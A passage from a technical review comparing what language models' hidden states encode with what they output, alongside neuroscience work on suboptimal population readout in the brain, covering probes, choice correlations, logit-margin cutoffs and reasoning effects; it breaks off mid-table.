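| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correctly ordered pairs. It ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", leaving two correctly ordered pairs.

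P(True) does better, mainly because "Volvo Buses" rises from the bottom to a tie for first. A tie does not count as a correct ordering, so "Volvo Buses" is ordered correctly in three pairs and "Volvo" in two. Four of the six answers score above 0.9, although BMW and Volvo can't both be right.

The probe ranks both correct answers highest, so K is 1. But its scores for "Volvo" and "BMW Group" differ by only 0.015, and if their order were reversed, K would fall to 7/8 and the model would no longer count as knowing the fact "perfectly". K, like the AUC, also doesn't depend on a cutoff. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the probe would have rejected every answer, including the two correct ones, because its highest score is below 0.5.

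#### Answers that never appear

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, though it did produce "Volvo". In 56% of the questions in the study, none of the 1,000 samples was correct in any wording. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer by hand, the probe scored it above every wrong one in 9% of questions, although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

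Chance explains little of this. The judge labelled an average of more than 200 answers for each question about spouses, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

An answer's absence from 1,000 samples shows only that the model rarely produces it. An answer with probability p is missing from 1,000 independent samples with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 37% for p = 0.001 and about 5% for p = 0.003. The missing answers therefore probably had chances of at most a few in a thousand. The models were also instructed to return only the answer, so they could not work toward a fact by writing out related ones.

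### What counts as the model's output

In the same experiment, the size of the gap depended on how the models' output was defined. With one greedy answer per question, the three models averaged 21.2% correct. Choosing the most common of 1,000 samples gave 22.0%, choosing the sample with the highest generation probability gave 22.3%, and choosing with the probe gave 23.7%. The probe's improvement over greedy decoding was 12% in relative terms but only 2.5 percentage points. Its improvement over generation probability was 1.4 points, more than half as large.

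A perfect judge of the same samples would have scored 44.3%, because that is how often they included a correct answer. The probe's score rose to 32.0% when the researchers added correct answers that the models had never produced. That figure can't be compared directly with the others, because the researchers had to know the correct answers to add them.

A large gap in K did not lead to a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap in K, at 57%, but the probe improved its accuracy by only one point, from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest gap, at 14%, and gained 3.3 points. K rises with correct ordering anywhere in the list, while a final answer depends only on which candidate comes first.

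P(True) was the best external method in every case, and it accounts for the small gap in Llama, where the probe led the two generation-based scores by considerably more. Generation probability measures how readily a model produces an answer, while P(True) and the probe both assess a supplied answer. Comparing the probe with generation probability therefore mixes the difference between hidden states and outputs with the difference between recognizing an answer and producing it. Only the comparison with P(True) comes close to isolating the difference between hidden states and outputs, but the test of choosing among samples did not include P(True).

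The format of a multiple-choice question can even reverse the result. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. They used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers, and scored new answers along that direction. They compared these scores with two kinds of output on three benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge. In cloze scoring, the researcher measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each option. In a lettered format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter.

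The hidden-state direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but it trailed the best lettered output in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. A study that used only cloze scoring would have appeared to find hidden knowledge in almost every case, even though the models' lettered output did better than the direction. Training the direction on 200 questions instead of 50 still left it 8.2 to 12.8 points behind the lettered output.

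The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. On this benchmark, the direction outperformed the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but the advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that most of the advantage came from something in the text of the answers that correlates with truth, and that the outputs of larger models come to match it.

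Besides the model's own answers, another useful baseline for a probe is a classifier given only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to read a model's hidden states before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier given only the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens. Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible answer could match or beat a probe, and they traced other performance gaps to a badly placed decision cutoff.

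### Larger models and reasoning models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because generating and labelling so many answers was expensive. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as well as a Mistral model and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion each. The questions were about cause and effect in short invented scenarios, some of which contradict common sense. In one of these, smoking might prevent lung cancer, and the model must answer from the scenario rather than from its training.

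Ding and Zhang trained their probe only on scenarios that agreed with common sense, then applied it to 80 that did not. The probe recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' Yes or No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. The gap did not close in larger Qwen models.

Changing the question nearly closed the gap. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 26% when asked whether one thing caused another, and 99% when asked to choose between two options that gave the cause and effect in opposite orders. Replacing Yes and No with True and False did not help. Reasoning step by step raised the same model's rate of Yes answers from 11% to 79%, although that rate does not measure accuracy.

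The probe's near-perfect score may also partly reflect the format of the questions. Ding and Zhang built matched pairs by swapping the cause and the effect in each question, and they acknowledge that this partly tied the correct label to the format. They therefore rely more on controlled items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the probe and the model's Yes and No answers were both right on all of these items, so this test shows that a probe can read the causal direction but not that it outperforms the model's answers. When the researchers left two kinds of item out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, while the model's answers remained perfect.

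*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested whether models could pick the larger of two numbers when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, well below what probes of their hidden states would predict. Even GPT-4.1, a much larger model, made many mistakes. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, those whose early layers gave better probe scores also tended to answer more accurately.

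In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, a probe can predict the final answer before the text reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the answers that DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) would eventually give, whether or not they were correct. On easy questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probes could do this far earlier than another model reading the written reasoning. The difference was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions where the written steps seemed to contribute more to the answer. When the researchers stopped a model as soon as the probe was confident, accuracy stayed about the same, and the model wrote up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and up to 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond.

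*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that turning on reasoning let models correctly answer simple factual questions that they could almost never answer without it, even though the questions required no chain of logic. Its experiments suggest that this happens both because generating extra tokens gives the model more computation, whatever the tokens contain, and because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

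*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separated facts that models had encoded from facts they had not. Among the facts that direct answers missed, thinking helped models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of those they had encoded, but only 5% to 15% of those they had not. Thinking also improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. Because the benefit depended so strongly on whether the model had encoded the fact, extra guesses probably don't fully explain it. A model may therefore be able to give some answers that never appear in 1,000 short samples if it can write more before answering.

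## Inefficient readout in the brain

Even when a population of neurons carries plenty of information about a stimulus, judgments can be poor if the brain weights the neurons badly. For a linear readout, a short calculation shows how much accuracy is lost with any set of weights.

### How weights set performance

The vector f′ lists the rate at which each neuron's average response changes when the stimulus changes slightly. The covariance matrix Σ describes the trial-to-trial noise in the responses. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, and its other entries hold the covariance of each pair of neurons.

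A linear readout with weights w forms a weighted sum of the responses. As the stimulus changes, the average of the sum changes at the rate w·f′, while noise gives the sum a variance of wᵀΣw. The information that the readout extracts is the squared rate divided by the variance:

J(w) = (w·f′)² / (wᵀΣw)

Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves J unchanged, so it is enough to hold w·f′ at 1 and look for the weights with the least noise. At that minimum, the gradient of the noise, 2Σw, must point along the gradient of the constraint, which is f′. It follows that

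w_best ∝ Σ⁻¹f′ and J_best = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′

The discrimination threshold is proportional to 1/√J. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, define the threshold at 68% correct, which makes it equal to 1/√J. A 75% criterion would multiply every threshold by the same constant.

Suppose two neurons have f′ = (1, 0.2), variances of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.8. The best weights are about (2.33, −1.67), which give J = 1 × 2.33 − 0.2 × 1.67 = 2.0. The first neuron alone gives a J of 1.0, and the second alone gives only 0.04. The second neuron gets a negative weight even though its response rises with the stimulus, because it responds weakly to the stimulus but shares most of its noise with the first neuron. Subtracting its response therefore removes much of that shared noise and little of the signal.

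Equal weights produce a signal of 1.2 and a variance of 3.6, so J falls to 0.4, lower than it would be using the first neuron alone. This raises the threshold by a factor of √(2.0/0.4), or about 2.2. Weighting each neuron by its own sensitivity, ignoring the shared noise, gives a J of 0.80.

The best weights can also perform poorly if the noise correlation changes. If it dropped to zero and the weights stayed at 7 to −5, J would be 0.49, about half its value for the first neuron alone.

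### Wrong weights or extra noise

An animal often responds differently to the same stimulus on different trials, and neuroscientists have usually attributed this to noise in the brain. Shadlen and colleagues argued in 1996 that the known noise in area MT could not account for the errors of monkeys judging moving dots, so they added "pooling noise" to their model between MT and the areas that control movement.

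Beck, Ma and colleagues proposed in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (2012) that much of the variability comes instead from a wrong internal model of the task. Their simplest example is a politician who receives approval ratings from two polling companies every week. One company samples 900 people and the other 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll a weight of 0.9, but a politician who assumes the samples are the same size will average the two. If true approval stays at 60%, the week-to-week standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points for the best estimate and about 2.6 for the simple average, even though averaging adds no randomness of its own.

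The effect can be much larger. Beck and colleagues simulated two linear filters that judged whether a striped patch tilted 5° one way or the other, with a little noise on each pixel. One filter matched the patch exactly, while the other matched stripes half as wide. When they rescaled the filters to have the same average output, the mismatched filter's output had a standard deviation 54 times that of the matched filter. In the terms used above, a filter that barely overlaps with the signal has a small w·f′, and amplifying its output to compensate also amplifies the noise.

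Adding neurons does not correct errors caused by badly weighted connections. Beck and colleagues simulated a network that combined sight and sound to locate an object, with random spiking in its output neurons. With the right connections, the effect of random spiking nearly vanished as the output layer grew. But when the connections gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, the extra error remained however many output neurons there were.

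Both filters would give constant answers if the pixel noise were zero, so the wrong weights only amplify existing noise. Harder tasks can produce errors without any internal noise. A system that recognizes handwritten digits must handle rotation, a nuisance variable. If it approximates the curved set of all possible 2s by a flat one, it will mistake some rotated 2s for 3s. Beck and colleagues argue that such approximations are unavoidable in most natural tasks, because exact inference takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect readout to be close to optimal in simple tasks, such as detecting a few photons in the dark, and to get worse as tasks become more complex.

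Late noise and bad weights can produce the same threshold. In the two-neuron example, with w·f′ fixed at 1, the best weights give a variance of 0.5 and equal weights give 2.5. An animal that used the best weights but added noise with a variance of 2.0 at the decision stage would have the same threshold as one that used equal weights and added no noise there.

Beck and colleagues suggest that Shadlen's pooling noise may be unnecessary in a model that accounts for monkeys stopping gathering evidence early. Cohen and Newsome's result with shorter counting times fits this suggestion. But stopping early differs from weighting neurons badly, so it doesn't show that the wrong internal model is the main source of error in this task.

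A more direct test would compare two stimuli that carry equal information about motion, one of which suits the brain's motion filters better. People's uncertainty should be about the same for both if it comes mainly from internal noise, but greater for the less suitable stimulus if it comes mainly from a poor match between filters and stimulus.

The two explanations can also apply together. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) had people judge the average orientation of several striped patches in six experiments. They concluded that people allow for noise in seeing the patches but not for the later noise that arises when they combine patches with different orientations. On this account, there is noise at a late stage, and the internal model is wrong because it omits that noise.

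### Inferring the readout from choices

Computing the best weights for a real brain would require recording every relevant neuron. Choice correlations offer a way around this. They measure how well a neuron's fluctuations predict the animal's estimate of the stimulus when the stimulus itself stays the same. For neuron k, with standard deviation σₖ, the choice correlation is

Cₖ = (Σw)ₖ / (σₖ √(wᵀΣw))

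The noise covariance Σ appears in the numerator, so a neuron with no weight can still have a choice correlation if it shares noise with neurons that have one. With the best weights, Σw is proportional to ΣΣ⁻¹f′, which is just f′. The covariance cancels, leaving

Cₖ = θ / θₖ

where θ is the animal's threshold and θₖ = σₖ/f′ₖ is the threshold of neuron k alone. Pitkow and colleagues (2015) used this relation in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* to test whether a readout is optimal. It requires recording only one neuron at a time while the animal performs the task.

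The two-neuron example shows how the test works. "Predicted" here means θ/θₖ, using whatever threshold the animal actually has:

| Readout | Threshold | Neuron 1: actual | Neuron 1: predicted | Neuron 2: actual | Neuron 2: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Neuron 1 only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Equal weights | 1.58 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
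| Best weights plus late noise | 1.58 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

When the animal reads only neuron 1, neuron 2 has no influence on the choice, but its choice correlation is 0.80, four times the prediction. The best readout gives neuron 2 a negative weight, but its choice correlation is positive. A neuron's high choice correlation is therefore poor evidence that the brain relies on it.

The last two rows have the same threshold but different choice correlations. Late noise lowers every neuron's choice correlation below the prediction by the same proportion. Bad weights change the pattern across neurons and can push some choice correlations above the prediction. A correlation cannot exceed 1, but the predicted one does here because the animal performs worse than one of its neurons does alone.

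In most experiments the animal chooses between two answers rather than reporting a continuous estimate. Researchers then measure choice probability, the AUC for how well a neuron's responses distinguish trials that ended in one choice from trials that ended in the other. A standard formula converts choice probabilities into approximate choice correlations.

### Two areas that track heading

Pitkow and colleagues applied the test to monkeys judging their direction of travel, to explain why single neurons predict choices as well as they do when so many neurons could contribute. This could be because shared noise limits the information in the population and the brain reads it almost optimally, or because the population carries much more information and the brain reads it with weights that ignore the correlations between neurons. The first explanation fit the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei,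 which process balance and movement, and the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), a region of visual cortex that responds to self-motion.

The ventral intraparietal area (VIP) did not fit so neatly. Its choice correlations were especially large, yet the area did not seem to influence behavior. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues examined this conflict using 129 neurons from MSTd and 88 from VIP. Each monkey sat on a platform facing a screen and reported whether it was heading left or right of straight ahead. It had to judge either from the platform's movement (the vestibular condition) or from moving patterns on the screen (the visual condition). The researchers plotted each neuron's measured choice correlation against θ/θₖ. An optimal readout would give a slope of 1:

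| Area | Vestibular slope (95% interval) | Visual slope (95% interval) | Effect of silencing the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTd | 1.11 (0.83 to 1.54) | 1.24 (0.94 to 1.78) | Thresholds rose |
| VIP | 2.37 (1.97 to 3.08) | 1.98 (1.41 to 2.74) | No significant change |

The slopes for MSTd are close to 1. Late noise of the kind Shadlen and colleagues proposed would push them well below 1, so there can be little of it. The slopes for VIP are about twice what an optimal readout would produce. Single neurons in the two areas had similar thresholds, so a difference in sensitivity cannot explain the high VIP slopes. The original VIP silencing experiment and the VIP recordings used different monkeys, but the researchers got a similar result when they silenced VIP in another monkey at sites where they had found high choice correlations.

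#### Too much weight or too little

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues show that the data are consistent with the brain either ignoring VIP or relying on it too heavily. Someone who relies too heavily on the less reliable of two instruments loses its information when it is taken away, but also stops overrating it, so their accuracy may end up about the same. Their accuracy would also stay the same if they had hardly used the instrument.

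The right conclusion depends on the noise. One model assumed that information keeps growing with the number of neurons. In this model, an optimal readout would avoid the noisiest patterns of activity, so choice correlations would be tiny. The measured correlations were large, which could arise only if the brain read mainly those noisy patterns. The inferred ratio of MSTd's weight to VIP's was 0.8, but the optimal ratio was 2.8, so VIP had too much influence. For a population of 1,000 neurons, the readout extracted less than 1% of the available information.

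The other model included information-limiting correlations, which a later section covers. The inferred ratio was 14 ± 7 and the best ratio was 9 ± 4, so VIP seemed to have too little influence, but the uncertainties leave even this in doubt. Efficiency was about 80%. Because the threshold varies as 1/√J, the lost information raised the threshold by only about 11%, from 1.98 to 2.20.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues prefer the second model because monkeys and people usually stop improving at such tasks after a few weeks of practice, whereas a brain that discarded 99% of its information should still have much room to improve. The argument is reasonable but indirect. They extrapolated the noise correlations within each area from pairs of neurons and had no measurements of correlations between the areas.

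Gradually silencing VIP should help decide between the models. If the brain gives VIP too much weight, mild silencing should improve the monkey's judgments before stronger silencing worsens them, and complete silencing should roughly double the choice correlations in MSTd. If the brain gives VIP too little weight, neither the judgments nor the MSTd correlations should change much.

Under either model, VIP could still have no role in the choice and merely share signals with areas that have one. Simple feedback from the decision would not explain VIP's large choice correlations, because it would pull the slope toward 1, but feedback can take more complicated forms. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* extends the theory to include feedback and finds that a neuron's relation to choice can vary with the stimulus, so a single number per neuron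 may miss part of the pattern. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* reports that choice signals in VIP are largely independent of the neurons' tuning to the stimulus. If so, a large choice probability in VIP may be weak evidence of how the brain uses the area to judge heading.

### Neurons with conflicting preferences

Cells in MSTd can be used to test whether choice signals depend on weights or only on shared noise. "Congruent" cells prefer the same heading whether the monkey feels or sees the motion. "Opposite" cells prefer, for example, leftward motion when the monkey feels it and rightward motion when the monkey sees it. When monkeys judge visual motion, congruent cells have choice probabilities above 0.5, but those of opposite cells tend to be below 0.5. So when an opposite cell fires more than usual, the monkey tends to choose against the cell's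 visual preference.

Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, simulated two explanations for the choice probabilities of opposite cells, using 1,000 model neurons, half congruent and half opposite. In the pure-correlation model, the readout excluded the opposite cells, which had choice probabilities only because they shared noise with congruent cells. In the selective-decoding model, the readout included the opposite cells and counted each one's activity as evidence for the heading it prefers in the vestibular condition, even when the monkey was judging visual motion.

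Both models could reproduce the pattern, but the pure-correlation model did so only if shared noise depended on how similar two neurons' vestibular preferences were. Earlier recordings from pairs of MSTd neurons had shown that it also depends on how similar their visual preferences are. A congruent cell and an opposite cell with similar vestibular preferences have dissimilar visual preferences, and vice versa. If both kinds of similarity matter equally, their effects cancel, and the opposite cells don't share the noise the model needs to reproduce the pattern. Gu and colleagues concluded that selective decoding fits the neural and behavioral data substantially better, although choice probabilities in large populations still require some correlated noise.

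The later recordings in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity* partly support them. In 33 opposite cells, which had opposed visual and vestibular heading preferences, the visual and vestibular choice signals pointed in the same direction. The expected relation between heading and choice signals appeared in the visual condition but was not significant in the vestibular condition, where responses were weak.

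Selective decoding of this kind impairs visual judgments, because the opposite cells' evidence counts toward the wrong answer. It also complicates the favorable conclusion about MSTd. Under an optimal readout, a neuron's choice correlation has the same sign as f′ₖ, but for opposite cells in the visual condition it tends to have the other sign. The average slope can therefore be near 1 even if some neurons are badly weighted. Using vestibular preferences in every condition might still be sensible for an animal that usually feels and sees its own motion at the same time.

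### One readout for many stimuli

Weights that are poor for one task may be a good compromise across several. Suppose the two neurons from the earlier example are also used to estimate a second stimulus feature, to which both respond equally, so that f′ = (1, 1). The weights that gave a J of 2.0 for the original feature give only 0.22 for the new one. Equal weights are best for the new feature, with a J of 1.11, but give only 0.4 for the original. Reading the first neuron alone gives 1.0 for both. If a brain had to use a single set of weights, this might be a reasonable compromise, and an experimenter who tested only the original feature would find that the brain used half the available information.

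Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, proposed that the brain does use such general weights. They wanted to explain why animals tend to perform better when the average noise correlation in their sensory cortex is lower, for example when they pay attention. This is puzzling because a decoder built for one specific task can usually ignore this kind of noise, so reducing it should hardly affect performance.

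Two monkeys watched a pair of striped patches flash on and off, and looked toward whichever patch changed orientation. The change could have any of five sizes, and the monkey received a reward for detecting any of them. Cues directed its attention to the patch that would change on 80% of trials. The researchers recorded from visual area V4, averaging 39 units per day in one monkey and 19 in the other. (A unit is one neuron or a small cluster.)

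They fitted a stimulus-based decoder to distinguish the middle-sized change from the starting orientation. They also fitted a choice-based decoder, which approximates the monkey's own readout, to predict whether the monkey would report a change, and then tested how well it distinguished the same two orientations. Attention greatly improved the choice-based decoder's performance but had little effect on the stimulus-based decoder's. The choice-based decoder also performed worse when average noise correlation was higher, with correlations of −0.38 and −0.30 in the two monkeys. For the stimulus-based decoder, these correlations were −0.07 and 0.13, neither significant.

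To test a fully general decoder, Ni and colleagues modeled the visual cortex and fitted a decoder to the model's responses to every orientation. Like the monkeys' readout, this decoder benefited greatly from attention and depended heavily on noise correlation. They also trained decoders on the recordings, using between one and four sizes of change. The more sizes a decoder had learned, the better it predicted the monkeys' choices about the middle-sized change.

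The proposed reason is that general weights have to reflect everything a neuron responds to. If two neurons both prefer vertical lines and the color red, a strong response from both could indicate either feature, and a general readout must reflect both preferences. Noise correlations tend to be highest between neurons with similar preferences, so the patterns a general readout relies on are often the noisiest.

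The experiment tested generality along only one dimension, orientation. The monkeys also had good reason to use a general strategy, because they could not know which change was coming and any change earned a reward. A decoder trained on a single size of change had an easier problem, so part of its advantage came from information the monkeys lacked. The experiment did not test whether animals keep using general weights after long practice with just two stimuli. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that people and animals can be very precise in some tasks, and that the brain may then use more specialized weights.

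An earlier experiment by Ruff and Cohen, which Ni and colleagues describe, suggests that attention does not change the readout weights. The researchers took the weights that predicted a monkey's choices in one attention condition and applied them to activity from the other. Performance was still better for attended stimuli. Attention seems to change the activity so that a fixed readout can make better use of it.

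### Synapses that keep changing

The brain may also be unable to maintain finely tuned weights. Synapses, the connections that set the weights, change size over hours and days, even in inactive cultured neurons. *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning* (Hendler, Segev and Shamir, 2026) calculates how random errors in the weights affect a readout.

In the model, N neurons distinguish a target from a distractor. The average neuron responds more to the target by an amount μ, and σ measures how much this difference varies across neurons. Every neuron has noise variance a, and every pair has noise correlation c. If a readout weights all neurons equally, the shared noise limits its signal-to-noise ratio. Optimal weights use the differences between neurons to cancel the shared noise, so the squared signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to N.

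Hendler and colleagues then added a random error with variance κ²/N to each weight. For very large populations, the signal-to-noise ratios approach

equal weights: μ / √(2a(c + κ²))

optimal weights: σ / √(2aκ²)

The optimal readout can no longer improve without limit. Equal weights do better whenever (μ/σ)² is greater than 1 + c/κ², where c is the noise correlation. If c is 0.1, μ need only be about 5% larger than σ when κ = 1, but must be more than three times as large when κ = 0.1. Adding more layers or recurrent connections did not remove the limit, because their synapses have errors too.

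In a population of 10,000 neurons with κ = 1, these errors are typically about 100 times the size of a typical tuned weight. If the errors shrink faster as the population grows, the optimal readout keeps improving with N. Hendler and colleagues favor the regime with large errors because smaller ones would make neurons at the next stage respond almost identically, whereas real neurons differ a great deal. They infer this from the variety of responses and do not measure how far synapses stray from their best values. The model also treats the errors as fixed and does not simulate the learning that might keep correcting them.

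Another argument for equal weights is that they are simpler to produce. Learning optimal weights generally requires feedback about the right answer, while a process that keeps synapses near a common average strength would be enough to make the weights roughly equal.

### Efficient or crude?

For decades, experiments have supported both efficient and crude readout. *A New Perceptual Bias Reveals Suboptimal Population Decoding of Sensory Responses* (Putzeys, Bethge and colleagues, 2012) describes studies in which the visual system seems to weight neurons flexibly, by reliability and relevance, and others in which it seems to pool sensitive neurons with many insensitive ones. The paper's own evidence for crude pooling is a systematic error, which random noise would not produce.

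People compared the fineness of two striped patterns hidden in visual noise. A pattern with 5.5 stripes per degree of visual angle looked like one with 3.8 when the noise contained only coarse detail, and like one with 7.2 when the noise contained only fine detail. An observer choosing between two known patterns should use only the evidence for those two. This bias toward the noise suggests that people also use evidence for patterns that could not have appeared.

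Putzeys and colleagues fitted a model of the primary visual cortex to these judgments and to a separate test of how faint a pattern people could detect. With a precise readout, the model could roughly match the bias if its neurons carried little information, but it then underestimated how well people detected faint patterns. The model fitted both sets of results only when its readout functions were about four octaves wide, a 16-fold range of stripe widths. Using two tasks helps to separate poor readout from poor encoding. But the researchers simulated the neurons instead of recording from them, and the result depends on assuming that the readout does not adjust for the background noise.

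Recent work has not settled whether the brain reads out information inefficiently. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) compared linear and nonlinear decoders of activity in several cortical regions and found that they identified the trial type about equally well. A weighted sum of the activity would therefore be enough to extract this information, but the result doesn't show that the brain uses the right weights. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* (2026) concludes that readout may often be suboptimal, partly because the activity patterns that best predict choices differ from those that best identify the stimulus. But this difference doesn't measure how much information the brain loses, because very different weights can extract nearly the same amount when many neurons carry redundant information.

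Correlated activity may also help signals reach later areas. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (2026) describes a study in which mice's choices were more likely to match the stimulus decoded from their neurons when those neurons' responses were more correlated. A neuron sums its inputs over a short time, so spikes that arrive together are more likely to make it fire. Readout weights that look poor because they favor correlated neurons may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of transmitting signals.

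The larger the gap between behavioral and decoding thresholds, the less plausible it is that bad weights explain all of it. Because information varies as the inverse square of the threshold, an animal whose threshold is three times the best possible uses about a ninth of the available information. Bad weights would have to lose roughly that much to explain why simulated pools of MT neurons outperformed monkeys. For the mice recorded by Stringer and colleagues, a behavioral threshold of 20° against a decoding threshold of 0.35° implies that behavior uses about 0.03% of the information. Readout that bad is possible in principle, since the mismatched filter simulated by Beck and colleagues increased the standard deviation by a similar factor of 54. But it would have to persist through training, and the learners simulated by Stringer and colleagues came close to the best linear decoder using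 only feedback on whether their answers were right.

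## Inefficient readout in language models

Researchers have to infer a brain's readout weights from an animal's choices, but they can look up a language model's final readout weights. When the model must answer YES or NO, its answer depends only on the sign of the logit margin:

m = u·h, with YES if m > 0 and NO if m < 0

The final hidden state h varies with the question, but the weights u do not.

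This step can fail in two ways. The direction u may not capture the information in h, so true and false statements get similar margins. Or the margins may separate true from false statements but all have the same sign, so the model always gives the same answer. A model that can write freely may also produce neither word, whatever its margin.

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues compare two AUCs to find out why:

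| Probe AUC | Margin AUC | Likely problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Misplaced decision cutoff | Move the cutoff |
| High | Near 0.5 | Readout direction misses the information | Use the hidden states |
| Low | Low | No linearly decodable information | None at the readout |

A gap between probe and output performance is hard to interpret without the margin. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written output detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior. But a model that ranked the cases almost perfectly and had a high threshold for flagging them could produce the same two numbers.

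### A model that always answers YES

The small model that answered YES 1,200 times was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues built the test from 600 short logical proofs. Half the trials gave the model a proof's premises and its true conclusion. For the other half, a language model made one edit that made the conclusion false. Most edits switched a statement between positive and negative. A few only rearranged the words, such as by swapping the subjects of two clauses.

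Qwen3-0.6B accepted another 503 false conclusions generated with fixed rules, and still always answered YES when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

The probe reached its AUC of 0.964 at layer 18. Probes of the first four layers scored 0.60 at most, so the network had to compute most of the signal. But a probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed, because a false conclusion can sound implausible on its own. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion was a grammatical sentence made of the same words with the roles swapped. On those trials the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

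Most of the information also reached the output. Without any probe or training, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. But all 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

To see how much the readout direction contributed to the failure, the researchers measured the separation between valid and invalid trials:

d′ = (average for valid − average for invalid) / standard deviation

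d′ was 1.72 along u and 2.28 along the probe's direction. Information, as defined in studies of brains, is proportional to the square of d′, so the model's readout captured about 57% of the information that the probe captured. This loss is substantial, but it doesn't explain why the model never answered NO.

### Moving the cutoff

If the cutoff is the main problem, changing it should recover most of the lost accuracy. Villuri and colleagues replaced the cutoff of zero with a value τ, which they fitted on some logical structures and tested on others, as they had with the probe. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, with a best τ of about 2.93. Since a margin is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, the corrected rule answers YES only if the model assigns YES at least e^2.93, or about 19, times the probability of NO.

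No other cutoff would do much better. If the margins of valid and invalid trials form two bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff lies halfway between them and gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 1.72 gives 80.5%, close to the observed 81.0%. The remaining errors occur because the margins rank some trials in the wrong order, which no single cutoff can fix.

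Corrections of this kind have been familiar since *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which studied models that classify text after seeing a few worked examples. The models favored labels that were common words or that appeared often or recently in the examples. To estimate this bias, the researchers replaced the text with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and recorded which label the model preferred. With two labels, the correction amounts to using the margin between them on the meaningless input as the new cutoff.

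That method failed on the logic task, with an accuracy of only 55.9%, and the estimated cutoff varied by two standard deviations depending on the meaningless input. Setting τ to the median margin worked as well as fitting it, at 81.0%. This needs no labelled trials, but it assumes that half of the conclusions are valid. The right cutoff also depended on how the question was phrased. A τ fitted to one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar average margin, but only 63% to 75% where the averages differed by two standard deviations.

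Four worked examples had nearly the same effect as the fitted cutoff. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 81%. The AUC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples did a little more than shift every margin by the same amount, because they also changed how trials ranked by margin (the rank correlation with and without examples was 0.79).

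Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%. Moving the cutoff on the original margins could not have raised it that far, so reasoning must have improved the ranking as well. This fits the earlier evidence that writing before answering gives a model more computation.

The bias toward YES predates training on feedback from human raters, since the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero and a margin AUC of 0.91. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favored yes and others no.

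### Larger models and different prompts

The bias toward YES disappeared in the larger Qwen3 models that Villuri and colleagues tested, but a different failure appeared:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
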